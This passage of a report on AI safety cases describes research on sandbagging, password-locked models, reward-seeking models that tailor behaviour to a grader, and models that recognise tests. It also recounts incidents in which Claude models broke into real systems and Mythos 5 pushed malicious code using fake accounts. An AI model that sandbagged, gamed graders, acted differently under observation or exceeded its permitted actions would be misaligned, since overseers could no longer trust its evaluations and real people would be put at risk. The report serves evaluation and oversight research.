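A model can ignore a prompt that asks it to do its best, but training changes its weights, which makes an ability harder to hide. Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research body), FAR.AI and Anthropic compared prompting and training on models they knew were hiding something. Such models are positive controls, which are known cases used to check a method, like the models with planted behaviours described earlier.

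In their game, a red team made five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbaggers, which the team had trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, a sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on one or more tests, to show that it still had the ability. The other three performed normally, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A blue team then had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained the models.

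The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers and missing one of the two sandbaggers. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked like genuine incompetence. Deception probes gave a correct signal on one sandbagger across many tests, but they also raised false alarms on harmless models because of the models' odd habits.

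In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers to questions from the test. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. This exposed the one the blue team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models.

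These false alarms matter to anyone who wants to know whether a model was sandbagging, but they matter much less for an inability argument. The developer can train a copy of the model on a few correct answers, test it again and use the higher score, whatever caused the increase. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a short-term measure. A single example is unlikely to teach a model a difficult skill it lacks, so a large increase in its score suggests the model already had the ability.

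The training works only if the examples come from the task on which the model is suspected of sandbagging. Training it on tasks where it was not sandbagging did not restore its performance on tasks where it was, and neither did training it not to refuse requests. A developer who wants to test whether a model can help with weapons therefore cannot rely on training with harmless chemistry exercises to reveal a hidden ability. Someone has to write correct answers to the dangerous task, which nobody can do if the task is beyond every expert.

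The sample is also very small. By the zero-failure calculation from earlier, a method that succeeds on two sandbaggers out of two could still fail on up to 78% of such models, at 95% confidence. To support the 5% failure rate in the worked example, the testers would need to succeed on 59 out of 59. Even that result would cover only the kind of sandbagger they had made. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons, which might resist the training. But a model that has to plan its sandbagging in written reasoning could be easier to catch. Their tests also had clear right answers, unlike tests of stealth or sabotage.

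### Models that aim to please the grader

A model may behave differently in a test even if it isn't trying to hide anything. Developers train language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to do what the developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

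Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. They used training because a model may recognise a test if its prompt describes the grader's preference. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to the model's supervisor.

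The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 trials.

| Stage of training | Believes that the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
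| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model keeps its promise 91% of the time if it predicts that honesty earns the reward, but only 13% of the time if it predicts that finishing the task does. It would therefore seem fairly trustworthy in a test that is recognizably about honesty. Because its behavior depends on the scoring it predicts, no number of tests that all suggest the same scoring will reveal the difference.

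Two checks support this reading. In the first, Højmark and colleagues used harmless preferences about coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks, in 14 coding evaluations. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences. When the documents described disagreements between other parties, the effect changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents of any kind. In the second, the researchers applied the method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This is another positive control, because the method gave a strong signal on a model known to chase reward.

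The results are weaker evidence about models on the market, because the o3 versions were unreleased and had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Both sets of documents made the early model break promises less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The method can also fail if the model recognises the test. In one transcript, the newer model gpt-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and followed the user. Following the user is the desired behaviour, but the model apparently did so because it thought it was being tested, so the transcript is poor evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

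More training may not remove the problem. If a model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it gets a high score, so training does not penalise it. Developers who find a bad behaviour and train against it may only teach the model what that particular test rewards.

### Realistic tests and signs of suspicion

If a model recognises tests by their artificial features, testers can try to remove those features. OpenAI did this for chat by having a new model continue real users' conversations, as described earlier. This is harder to do for agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. A simulated workplace needs working websites and plausible colleagues to be convincing, and a connection to the real internet would supply both.

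Testers usually worry that a model will behave too well because it thinks it is in a test. A model that wrongly thinks it is in a simulation may also do real harm that it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but that search left out some tests that had also had internet access. It later found the fourth, widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and found no other case as serious.

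Testers can also measure suspicion directly, most simply by reading the model's written reasoning. The latest figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This does not show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that its suspicion changed what it did.

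It does make good behaviour harder to interpret. If a model with this rate of suspicion behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, the zero-failure calculation gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its rate of bad behaviour, but only for situations that arouse as much suspicion as the tests did. About 40 of the runs would contain no sign of suspicion, and good behaviour in 40 runs gives a weaker limit of about 7%. The model may have been suspicious even in those 40 runs, because a model can act on a belief that it never writes down.

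For this reason, researchers also look in a model's activations for signs that it recognises a test. They can train a probe on examples of tests and ordinary use, then check whether the probe responds during a safety test. They can also weaken the corresponding pattern in the activations and rerun the test. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. If its behaviour doesn't change, either recognising the test had no effect or the researchers altered the wrong pattern. Both methods have the weaknesses of the internal tools discussed earlier. A probe for "this is a test" may respond to the formal style of test questions, much as the deception probes in the sandbagging game responded to double negatives.

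### Replaying a real incident

Testers rarely know how a model behaves when the stakes are real, so they usually have nothing to compare a simulation with. An accident at AISI in July 2026 gave them a comparison. AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a security exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice, and that the safeguards in Anthropic's generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that no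 real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model attacked the maintainer because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. The researchers recreated the incident in a simulation. As in the real incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The attack rate did not fall when AISI told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

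These results weaken the excuse considerably, because correcting a mistaken belief should have reduced the attacks if the belief had caused them. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is still weaker evidence, so this advice treats the two unequally. That is reasonable for a safety case, where wrongly clearing a model is usually the worse mistake.

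The replays are also tests, and Mythos 5 may have doubted the statement that its target was real. But unlike with an invented scenario, investigators know the model did the same thing when the maintainer and the software project were real.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the attacks became less frequent. The improvement may come from better training or from better recognition of tests. Both would reduce attacks in a replay, but only better training would protect a real maintainer. Runs in which a newer model shows no suspicion, in either its reasoning or its activations, would help separate the two explanations, but there will be few such runs if the model is suspicious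 nearly all the time. Published accounts of the incident may also make the scenario easier for future models to recognise.

### Which doubts have become smaller?

When a task has a known solution, developers can now reduce doubt about weak elicitation by training a copy of the model on a demonstration. DeepMind, for instance, could demonstrate how to cover its tracks in a stealth test, train a copy of the model on that example and report the new score. If the copy still failed, that would be much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than 50 failed retries by the original. The same training also reduces doubt about sandbagging, but researchers have shown this in very few models, and only for abilities they had hidden with a password. Nobody yet knows how well it works on a model that hides abilities strategically, rather than because researchers trained it to.

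Researchers have mainly measured evaluation awareness and the pursuit of reward. They know how often one model considered that it might be in a test, and how far another changed its behaviour to suit its grader. A treatment that seemed to reduce either behaviour would face the same difficulty as the replays, because a model that had become better at hiding its suspicion would look the same as one that had stopped being suspicious. Developers also cannot rely on monitoring models in use to catch what the tests miss, because *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening.

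A developer can therefore defend a low value for *e* in the formula above if further training on the dangerous task fails to bring out the ability, but there is not yet enough evidence to defend a low value for *s*. If the claim concerns how a model will behave, the safety case should report how often the model showed signs of suspecting a test, and give separate results for the runs without such signs.

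## Does searching for doubts, or outside review, make a case stronger?

DeepMind's researchers published reasons to doubt their own safety case, but few developers have a commercial incentive to do so. The people who write a safety case usually work for an organisation that wants to deploy the system. Even careful writers may have confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for an expected conclusion and overlook evidence against it.

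Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. An engineer assigned to write such an argument has an incentive to collect favourable evidence and then stop. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems Leveson identifies. In testimony on offshore drilling, which appears in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson described a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

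The standard example is the loss of a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, over Afghanistan in September 2006. Leaking fuel caught fire on an exposed hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to the manufacturers, who concluded that it was safe. Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called their work "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he added that they had failed to deal properly with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. The engineers and crews at the aircraft's home base took no part in the work, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, but wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would ask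 why a hazard might make the aircraft unsafe instead of setting out to prove it safe.

The Nimrod disaster shows that a safety case can hide a fatal risk, but not how often this happens. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson objects that Leveson relied too heavily on Nimrod and gave no source for saying that some industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson accepts the point about confirmation bias, but argues that a strong regulator can counter it by challenging the case. Wilkinson helped build the British and Australian offshore regimes, and so was well informed but not neutral. Wilkinson and Leveson agree that rigorous studies are scarce. Major accidents are rare, and the effect of a safety case is hard to separate from everything else a company does. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins think some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, but they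 also consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

### How engineers record and resolve doubts

One response is to make engineers search for problems in their own safety cases. They write each specific reason for doubt, called a defeater, into the case and then try to show that it is false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, took three kinds of defeater from research on argument. In the examples below, the claim is that the pedestrian detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and the evidence is a run of 29,956 tests without a miss.

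| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example | If the example is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The detector misses people in wheelchairs often enough to exceed the limit | The claim is false |
| Undermining | The evidence | The labels leave out some pedestrians, so the test did not count every miss | The claim may be true, but the test record is unreliable |
| Undercutting | The inference | The test contains a smaller share of night scenes than real use | The test record may be accurate, but it does not establish the miss rate on the road |

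If a rebutting defeater is true, the developer has to change the detector or the claim. For the other two kinds, better evidence or a better argument may be enough.

Goodenough and colleagues based their method on an idea of the philosopher Francis Bacon, that confidence in a hypothesis grows as people find and remove reasons to doubt it. Engineers now call the method eliminative argumentation. It works as follows:

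1. The team writes down a claim, the evidence for it and the rule that connects them. Authors often leave the rule unstated. For example, a case that lists hazards and shows that each is under control relies on the rule that a system is safe if all its hazards are under control.
2. The team asks how the claim, the evidence and the rule could each be wrong, and records every answer as a defeater.
3. The team looks for evidence or analysis that shows each defeater to be false.
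4. If a defeater turns out to be true, the team repairs the system or changes the claim. If a system sometimes fails in the cold, for instance, the developer can fix it or forbid its use below freezing.

In Assurance 2.0, authors first build a positive argument and then use defeaters to attack it (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*). A reviewer can start with a doubt as vague as "I think there's something missing here" and make it precise later. Until someone resolves the doubt, the software marks the doubted part of the argument and every claim that depends on it as unsupported.

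An investigation can either sustain a defeater (confirm that it is true) or refute it. If it is sustained, the case's writers must change the argument and perhaps the system, unless they can justify accepting the flaw as an insignificant residual risk. If it is refuted, they can keep it as a comment for later reviewers who have the same worry. Someone can also challenge the evidence for a defeater with a second defeater, but the second one has to raise a new concern, not just repeat that the original claim is true.

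### One doubt about the detector

The earlier example of labellers who overlook people in deep shadow shows how a team can handle a defeater. A reviewer who sees the 29,956 clean tests may at first suspect only that the labels are wrong. The team restates this doubt as a specific undermining defeater: "The labellers overlooked pedestrians in deep shadow, and the detector missed some of the same people."

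The team compares the labels with heat-camera recordings from the test car and finds 30 unlabelled pedestrians, 15 of whom the detector missed. This sustains the defeater. The measured miss rate is now about 5 in 10,000, so the claim itself is also false for this version of the detector.

The team retrains the detector on more images of people in shadow, then runs 29,956 new tests on it, using the heat camera to check the labels. The detector misses nobody, so the team can mark the original defeater as resolved and record how.

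Another reviewer then challenges the new evidence. On very hot days, the road may be about as warm as a person, so the heat camera may miss the same people the labellers missed. The team could check the hot-day recordings with a laser scanner, or restrict the claim to cooler weather. It could also accept the doubt as a residual risk, but would then have to allow for it in the calculation. Suppose 2% of encounters happen on very hot days, and the team can defend a miss rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 on those days. Those days would contribute at most 0.2 misses per 10,000 encounters overall. The detector would then have to miss fewer than about 0.82 in 10,000 in other weather, and showing this takes about 36,700 tests without a miss instead of 29,956.

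### Why counting defeaters is a poor measure

Goodenough and colleagues propose measuring confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, which they call a Baconian probability. In their example, they check a program with four blocks of code for errors that make a block fail every time it runs. A single successful test runs three of the blocks, which eliminates three of the four rebutting defeaters. It also eliminates the one undercutting defeater, because a block that has run successfully cannot, by definition, contain such an error. The fourth rebutting defeater remains, along with three undermining defeaters: the test oracle may be wrong, the results may come from another version of the program, and the report of which blocks ran may be mistaken. The count is therefore 4 out of 8.

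This does not mean the claim is 50% likely to be true. If each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such an error, the program is 99.6% likely to be free of them before the test and 99.9% likely afterwards. Goodenough and colleagues prefer the count because it shows how much of the checking the team has done, but someone deciding whether to release the program also needs to know how likely the claim is to be true.

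The count also depends on how the argument's writers divide it up. The program has two possible paths through its four blocks, and the test follows one of them. If the writers argue about paths instead of blocks, the same test of the same program eliminates one of two rebutting defeaters instead of three of four. Goodenough and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the counts of different arguments.

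The count treats all defeaters as equally important, a limitation they also acknowledge. A team that resolves 20 trivial defeaters and leaves one fatal one open scores 20 out of 21, higher than a team that resolves two out of three serious defeaters, even though the second team's remaining defeater may be less dangerous. Searching harder can even lower the score. A team that has resolved all 8 of its defeaters and then thinks of 2 more drops from 8 out of 8 to 8 out of 10, while a team that stopped looking keeps its perfect score. The list of unresolved defeaters is more informative than the count, especially if it includes how much harm each could cause.

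Researchers also disagree about whether resolving a defeater should increase confidence at all. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe one view that resolving a defeater only returns the argument to its state before anyone raised the doubt, and another that finding and resolving it deserves some credit. The answer may depend on what the reviewer believed beforehand. A reviewer who had never thought about label errors should end up about as confident as before, once someone has raised the possibility and ruled it out. A reviewer who had already discounted the test results because of possible label errors can now become more confident.

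### What happens when engineers look for doubts

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 engineers and other practitioners who had worked on real assurance cases. All 19 had used some form of peer or independent review to assess confidence, 12 had used defeaters and 9 checklists. One of them said that using the method for the first time on a product that already had several safety cases revealed "something like 25 problems that we had not seen previously", about 12 of which the company could not easily fix.

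BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system for safety-critical products, including cars. According to the company's account in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), it wrote six assurance cases for this system between 2010 and 2016, and all of them satisfied the auditors. For the next certification, in 2018, its engineers used eliminative argumentation and found more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed. Some took long enough to repair that the company sent the certification body 13 requests for permission to fix them later under an agreed plan.

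Part of the improvement came from asking programmers a different question. The company required them to publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submitted a change for review. Safety engineers had previously asked whether people followed this rule. The programmers said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported them. In 2018, the engineers asked whether anyone could think of a time when people had not followed it. Some programmers said that colleagues published the results with the first version of a change, but not always with later versions. They had worried about this for some time but had not thought it serious enough to report.

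Another doubt was whether the errors that engineers deliberately introduced into the operating system during tests resembled the random errors that occur in real use. They could not show that they did. The company then made the tests more realistic, which six successful certifications had not led anyone to do. The original tests had the same weakness as a pedestrian test with the wrong mixture of scenes.

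The QNX account is also evidence about ordinary audits. If auditors approve a case whether or not it contains problems of this kind, their approval has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that the case has none. Approval may still be good evidence about other kinds of problem.

The evidence that searching for defeaters helps is weaker than it looks from the number of problems found. The QNX account compares work before and after a change of method, and no second team was using the old method in 2018. A fresh look by any method might have found something, and Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found all the examples he gives. The total includes both trivial problems and ones that needed long-term changes, and Hobbs does not say how many could have led to an accident. The anonymous interview and the company's account may also describe the same product, so they should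 not count as two independent successes.

In a controlled experiment, researchers could give several teams the same safety case with known flaws planted in it, and ask only half the teams to use defeaters. Comparing the flaws found, the false alarms and the hours spent would separate the effect of the method from the effect of taking another look. The experiment would also show how many of the planted flaws a careful search misses.

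The practitioners also reported difficulties. The method has no clear rule for when to stop looking for doubts, whereas some established hazard analysis methods have criteria for completeness. A team may stop because it has run out of doubts or time, and the finished case can look the same either way. Authors can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, which makes a case look more thoroughly challenged than it is. Some practitioners also worried that readers unfamiliar with the method would unfairly criticize a case that still listed resolved defeaters, which gives authors a reason to delete a record that would help the next reviewer.

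### An outside review of DeepMind's case

The review of DeepMind's scheming case shows what outsiders can find using mainly published documents. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had little other contact with the company.

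The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. Two of them then searched the whole argument for defeaters, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work. The team also worked out independently how a model used inside the company could cause severe harm, to check whether DeepMind had missed a way this could happen.

The reviewers found some of the most basic problems in the wording of the claim. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had relied on the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or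 had published it only as research.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, citing two software failures. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth, because ordinary controls didn't stop one bad change.

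The CrowdStrike example seriously challenges DeepMind's premise. The outage was an accident, but a model might be able to make a similar change deliberately and have it look like an accident. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the company's losses were less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Neither example shows how easily a model could get such a change past DeepMind's controls, which the published case does not describe in detail.

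The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show stealth or situational awareness on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim about deployment. The two people who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them examine it from different angles, but they did not find the resulting ratings directly useful.

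They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that an important part of the safety case fails. In one, they argue that the tests cannot justify the inability claim, partly because DeepMind has not ruled out sandbagging and partly because the stealth tests overlap more than their number suggests. In another, they build on DeepMind's own doubts about human oversight, adding that people may trust a model too readily or tire of false alarms. In the third, they argue that testing a model is not enough without evidence about how the company develops and manages it, which other safety-critical industries require.

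DeepMind did not settle these doubts by listing defeaters itself. It said its case would hold in the near future despite them, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, authors cannot treat a case as complete while a defeater is unresolved, even if they discuss it openly. The review therefore reduced the confidence readers should place in the case, but it also identified improvements, such as a narrower top claim, a description of the system and its oversight, and more realistic tests.

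The review has limits. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as Leveson recommends, which is a good way to find problems but not to estimate the overall risk. They also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have intended the case as research. Bloomfield, a co-creator of Assurance 2.0, helped design the review's methodology, so the results are not independent evidence that Assurance 2.0 works better than other methods.

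### Independence, access and cost

Independent reviewers do not always examine a safety case thoroughly. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, but the safety case still missed the main dangers. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance. At an earlier inquiry into a British rail crash at Ladbroke Grove, a former railway inspector made much the same complaint, testifying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

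An outsider may also lack the knowledge needed to find a problem. At QNX, the programmers already knew that colleagues were skipping a step, and the safety engineers learned of it only by asking a better question. Haddon-Cave wanted the people who fly and maintain an aircraft to play a major part in writing its risk case. DeepMind's reviewers, as outsiders, noticed terms and assumptions that people inside the company may have stopped questioning. But they had no description of the deployed system, so they could only guess how some of the dangers might arise. A strong review therefore needs reviewers who have no stake in the release and can consult people who know how the system works.

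The closest precedents for reviewing a frontier developer's risk assessment come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It published reviews of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. DeepMind's reviewers say one difference between their work and METR's is that they had limited contact with the developer. Close contact lets reviewers ask for missing evidence, but readers also need to know about any limits the developer set on what reviewers could see or publish.

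DeepMind's reviewers accept that companies will keep some evidence secret for security or commercial reasons. They recommend that a developer say when it is withholding evidence, explain that evidence's role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. Outside readers could then tell a claim with confidential support from one with none. They would still have to rely on the trusted reviewers' judgement of the confidential part, so it matters who chose those reviewers and whether they can report disagreement.

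Four person-months is little work for a large AI developer, but the three months it took could be a bigger obstacle. DeepMind's case covered successor models for only four months, so a three-month review that began on the day of publication would have left one month to use the results. The review also included only one round of criticism, with no time for the company to reply and the reviewers to check its answers.

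A first review could be much faster. The reviewers of DeepMind's case, particularly those with more experience of AI and safety engineering, noticed many of their concerns on first reading and developed them in detail later. They say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. But they could only publish their objections, and early rejection would require someone with the authority to send a case back. Offshore regulators in Britain and Australia can challenge a company's safety case in this way, and Wilkinson considers an effective regulator essential to making safety cases work.

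## How do separate pieces of evidence add up, and can the result be a number?

A reviewer who has checked every part of a safety case still has to judge the whole. The case for the pedestrian detector might contain a long test without a miss, an audit of the labels, a proof about the braking controller and a list of resolved defeaters. Each leaves some doubt. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate how much doubt remains about the top claim. The arithmetic is usually easy, but the result depends on how the doubts relate to one another and on numbers that somebody has to supply.

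### Two lines of evidence for one claim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, consider the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that normal operation never runs but that a fault might activate. Testing gives the assessor 95% confidence in the claim. Static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. The doubts are therefore 5% and 10%. If the two methods fail independently, static analysis removes nine-tenths of the doubt that testing leaves:

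$$\text{doubt} = 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$$

If testing and static analysis miss problems independently, the joint confidence is 99.5%. But if static analysis misses every problem that testing misses, the joint confidence is only 95%, the same as for testing alone. The possible range is much wider when each line of evidence is weak. Two lines that give 49% each would give 74% together if they were independent, but the joint confidence could be anywhere from 49%, if they cover exactly the same concerns, to 98%, if they cover entirely different ones.

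Independence therefore needs its own justification. Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as a separate claim and multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in that claim. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the two methods are independent, the result is 0.995 × 0.9, or 89.5%. They conclude that diverse evidence adds little when its independence is doubtful. However, 89.5% is less than the 95% from testing alone, so an assessor who followed the rule literally would do better to discard the static analysis. The multiplication assumes zero confidence when independence fails, although the assessor would still have 95% even if the evidence overlapped completely. Allowing for that gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%, so 89.5% is a cautious lower limit rather than a best estimate.

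Multiplying doubts also ignores what the assessor believed before seeing any evidence. If the assessor started at even odds, confidence levels of 95% and 90% correspond to likelihood ratios of 19 and 9, which together give odds of 171:1, or 99.4%. This is close to the 99.5% that comes from multiplying the doubts. But if the assessor was already 80% confident, the likelihood ratios are only 4.75 and 2.25, and together they raise the odds from 4:1 to about 43:1, or 97.7%. The remaining doubt is more than four times the result of the multiplication, because the 95% and the 90% both included the same initial belief and multiplying the doubts counted it twice.

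### When a second favourable result lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, used a probability model to study arguments that support the same claim with both testing and formal verification. In one plausible example, adding the second line of evidence reduced the doubt to a third of its previous level. In other cases, adding a second line of entirely favourable evidence left less confidence in the claim than the first line alone had given. They did not say how often this happens when experts judge real systems.

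A simple example with the pedestrian detector shows how this can happen. A reviewer gives a 50% chance to the claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and a 10% chance to the labelling software having a fault that hides every miss. The detector passes a long test if no misses are recorded. If the labels are sound, a detector that satisfies the claim has a 50% chance of passing, and one that does not has a 5% chance. If the labels are faulty, every detector passes.

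One clean test raises the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 79%. A second clean test, on other roads but with the same labelling software, lowers it to 76%, and a third lowers it to 68%. The reviewer increasingly suspects the labels, because even a good detector should have missed someone by now. The probability that the labels are faulty rises from 10% to 29% after one clean test and to 47% after two. If the team had checked the second test with a heat camera that could not share the fault, the same clean result would have raised confidence to 97%. When a team can run only one more test, it should choose one that would still work if the assumptions behind the first test were wrong.

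### Rules for other kinds of argument step

Using two methods to look for the same problem is only one way that smaller claims can support a larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby give a different rule for each way.

If the smaller claims cover separate risks, the confidence in each can be combined as an average weighted by its share of the risk. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards at once. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three parts, the average is 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 95 + 0.1 × 80, or 90.5%. Multiplying by 99% confidence that the list of risks is complete reduces this to 89.6%.

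The average suits a question such as whether a car will handle its next dangerous situation, since that situation will fall into one category or another, but not the claim that *all* the hazards are under control. The probability that several statements are all true cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one, which here is 80%. An assessor who reports 90.5% for that claim has made an error in probability, even if every input is right.

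Evidence is nested when one piece covers only concerns that another already covers, and the smaller piece then adds nothing. If a test on 50,000 images gives 90% confidence and a report on 10,000 of the same images gives 80%, the combined confidence is 90%.

In a chain of steps, every step must succeed, and each depends on the ones before it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett, Fox, Krook and others, gives the example of taking a language model offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The developer must detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more days, and switch the model off within one more. With confidence of 48%, 81% and 56% in the three steps, each given that the earlier ones succeed, the confidence in the whole chain is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or 22%.

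The table applies these rules to three smaller claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, using Bloomfield and Rushby's figures.

| How the three claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the larger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Each removes doubts about the larger claim independently | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 99.7% |
| The weaker ones cover nothing new | The highest of the three | 90% |
| They cover separate risks, weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted average | 86.5% |
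| Each depends on the ones before (89% and 95% for the later links if the earlier ones hold) | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 61.2% |
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they relate | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | At least 55% |

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the last two rules for every step of an argument. They now keep them for special cases, because in long arguments the rules always gave very low confidence in the top claim. The newer rules give higher figures, but these are valid only if the assessor has identified the relationship correctly. Depending on the rule, the same three inputs can produce anything from 55% to 99.7%, so the reason for choosing a rule deserves at least as much scrutiny as the inputs.

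### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. The assessor fills in a table of probabilities for each node, and software applies Bayes' rule to the whole diagram.

Bloomfield and Rushby's example concerns a program that has passed its tests. Engineers derive both the program and the test oracle from the specification, so if the specification is wrong, both are more likely to be wrong, and a wrong oracle can pass a wrong program. In their network, a correct program passes with probability 98.5% and an incorrect one with probability 33%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 3. The calculated confidence after a pass is 99.5%, mostly because the inputs already made the program 98.5% likely to be correct. A reader who saw only the final figure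 would think the tests were much better evidence than they were. The network was still useful for finding where effort would help, since requiring an easily tested specification before testing began cut the chance of passing an incorrect program from 33% to 13%.

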